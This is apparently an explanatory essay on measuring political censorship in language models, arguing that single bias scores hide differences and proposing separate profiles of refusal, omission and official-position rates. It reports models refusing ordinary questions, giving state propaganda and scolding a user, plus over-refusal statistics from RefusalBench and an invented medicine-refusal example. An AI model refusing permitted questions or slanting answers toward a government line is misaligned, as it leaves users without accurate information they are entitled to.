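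People can also define a score as an index and then interpret it as a trait. *A widely used corporate digital-transformation index is not fully measurement-invariant* describes an example from business research, where researchers compare an index based on word counts across firms, industries and years as if it were a single quantity. That comparison assumes invariance, which the index only partly satisfies. The paper also cautions that a failed test of the hidden-trait model doesn't automatically discredit the composite score. Similarly, xAI's high SpeechMap score is a sound summary of how its models responded to SpeechMap's questions, but taking it as evidence that they are open in general assumes a trait that nobody has shown to exist.

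### One score for refusing, reframing and lying

The LessWrong benchmark of Chinese bias goes further and combines different kinds of response in one number. It tested several Chinese models and two others on 250 of the more controversial questions from a generated set of 32,271. A judge model from OpenAI scored each answer from 1 to 5 for bias. The judge's instructions list refusing, reframing key facts, distorting them and lying as possible faults, but don't explain what a 2 or a 4 means.

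This makes the average score hard to interpret. Suppose model P answers half of the questions perfectly, scoring 1, and refuses the other half, scoring 5. Model Q never refuses but gives the official position every time, scoring 3. Both average 3. If a 5 is so bad that it should count as 9, P averages 5 and Q still averages 3. If a 3 is nearly as bad as a 5 and should count as 4.5, with a 4 raised to stay above it, P still averages 3 and Q averages 4.5. Both changes keep the five scores in the same order, so the order alone isn't enough to rank P and Q.

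Answers that give users very different information can also get the same score. One question asked whether Chinese workers may freely organize independent unions. GLM and MiniMax, both Chinese models, each scored 4. One answer claimed that workers have the right to form unions in accordance with the law. The other scolded the user for a "serious misunderstanding" but stated that any organization calling itself an independent union is illegal. The second answer is more hostile, but it answers the user's question.

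When asked about a revolutionary site in Pyongyang, GLM praised the leadership of the Workers' Party of Korea, and this answer also scored 4. It is clearly propaganda, but for the North Korean government, which raises doubts about whether all the high scores reflect Chinese bias.

The author presents the benchmark as a small, rough experiment, and it is useful for finding unexpected answers like these. The judge also labeled the kinds of fault in each answer, so a more informative breakdown should be possible without running the models again.

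### Separate figures instead of a score

A profile reports several figures for each model and leaves them separate. It can divide results by topic, by form (such as refusal, omission or doctrine) and by selectivity between matched requests. Here is an invented profile of P and Q:

| Test | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese politics: refuses | 50% | 0% |
| Chinese politics: gives the official position | 0% | 100% |
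| Matched questions on other countries: refuses | 5% | 0% |
| Matched questions on other countries: gives an official position | 0% | 10% |
| Medicine: refuses | 5% | 30% |

The models tied on the 1-to-5 score, but they have little in common in the table. Selectivity also needs a separate figure for each form of censorship, because Q has no gap in refusals between China and other countries but a gap of 90 percentage points in how often it gives an official position. Publishing the rates for China and for other countries, not just the gap, lets readers see when a rate near 0% or 100% has limited the gap.

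Some studies already report parts of a profile. Weidener and colleagues found that 30.2% of responses across all the models on RefusalBench were direct or indirect refusals and another 15.8% were partial answers. Noels and colleagues give separate rates for errors, preset messages and model-generated refusals. They found that YandexGPT, Qwen and Mistral produced model-generated refusals significantly more often than the other models. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* separately tests how firmly models refuse under attack, using 144 political prompts in three languages.

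*Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* (Wachter, Radloff and colleagues, 2025) uses one item response model for whether an LLM declines to respond to a political statement, and a separate one for whether its answers lean left or right. The two unmodified LLMs in the study often avoided taking a position and didn't show a clear bias. A test that recorded avoidance as a neutral answer would have made them look balanced. The study tested only six LLMs, four of which the researchers had trained to be partisan, so it is better as a demonstration of the method than as evidence about chatbots in general.

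Profiles have drawbacks. Five topics, four forms and two languages make 40 figures per model. If a tester spreads 1,000 responses evenly over them, each figure rests on 25 responses and has a margin of error of up to about 20 percentage points. Many readers will also average the figures, which gives each one equal weight. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues recommend that anyone who combines separate abilities justify the weights.

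Choosing prompts carefully can reduce the number needed. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues selected 25 prompts for each of their three factors. For models not used in the selection, these short tests gave nearly the same ranking as the full set, with rank correlations of 0.94 for strictness, 0.83 for truthfulness and 0.89 for contextual harm. This works only if the prompts behind each figure measure the same trait. A row for "politics" that averages prompts about Tiananmen with prompts about American abortion law could misdescribe two models as badly as a single score does, so each row also needs the tests for a single trait.
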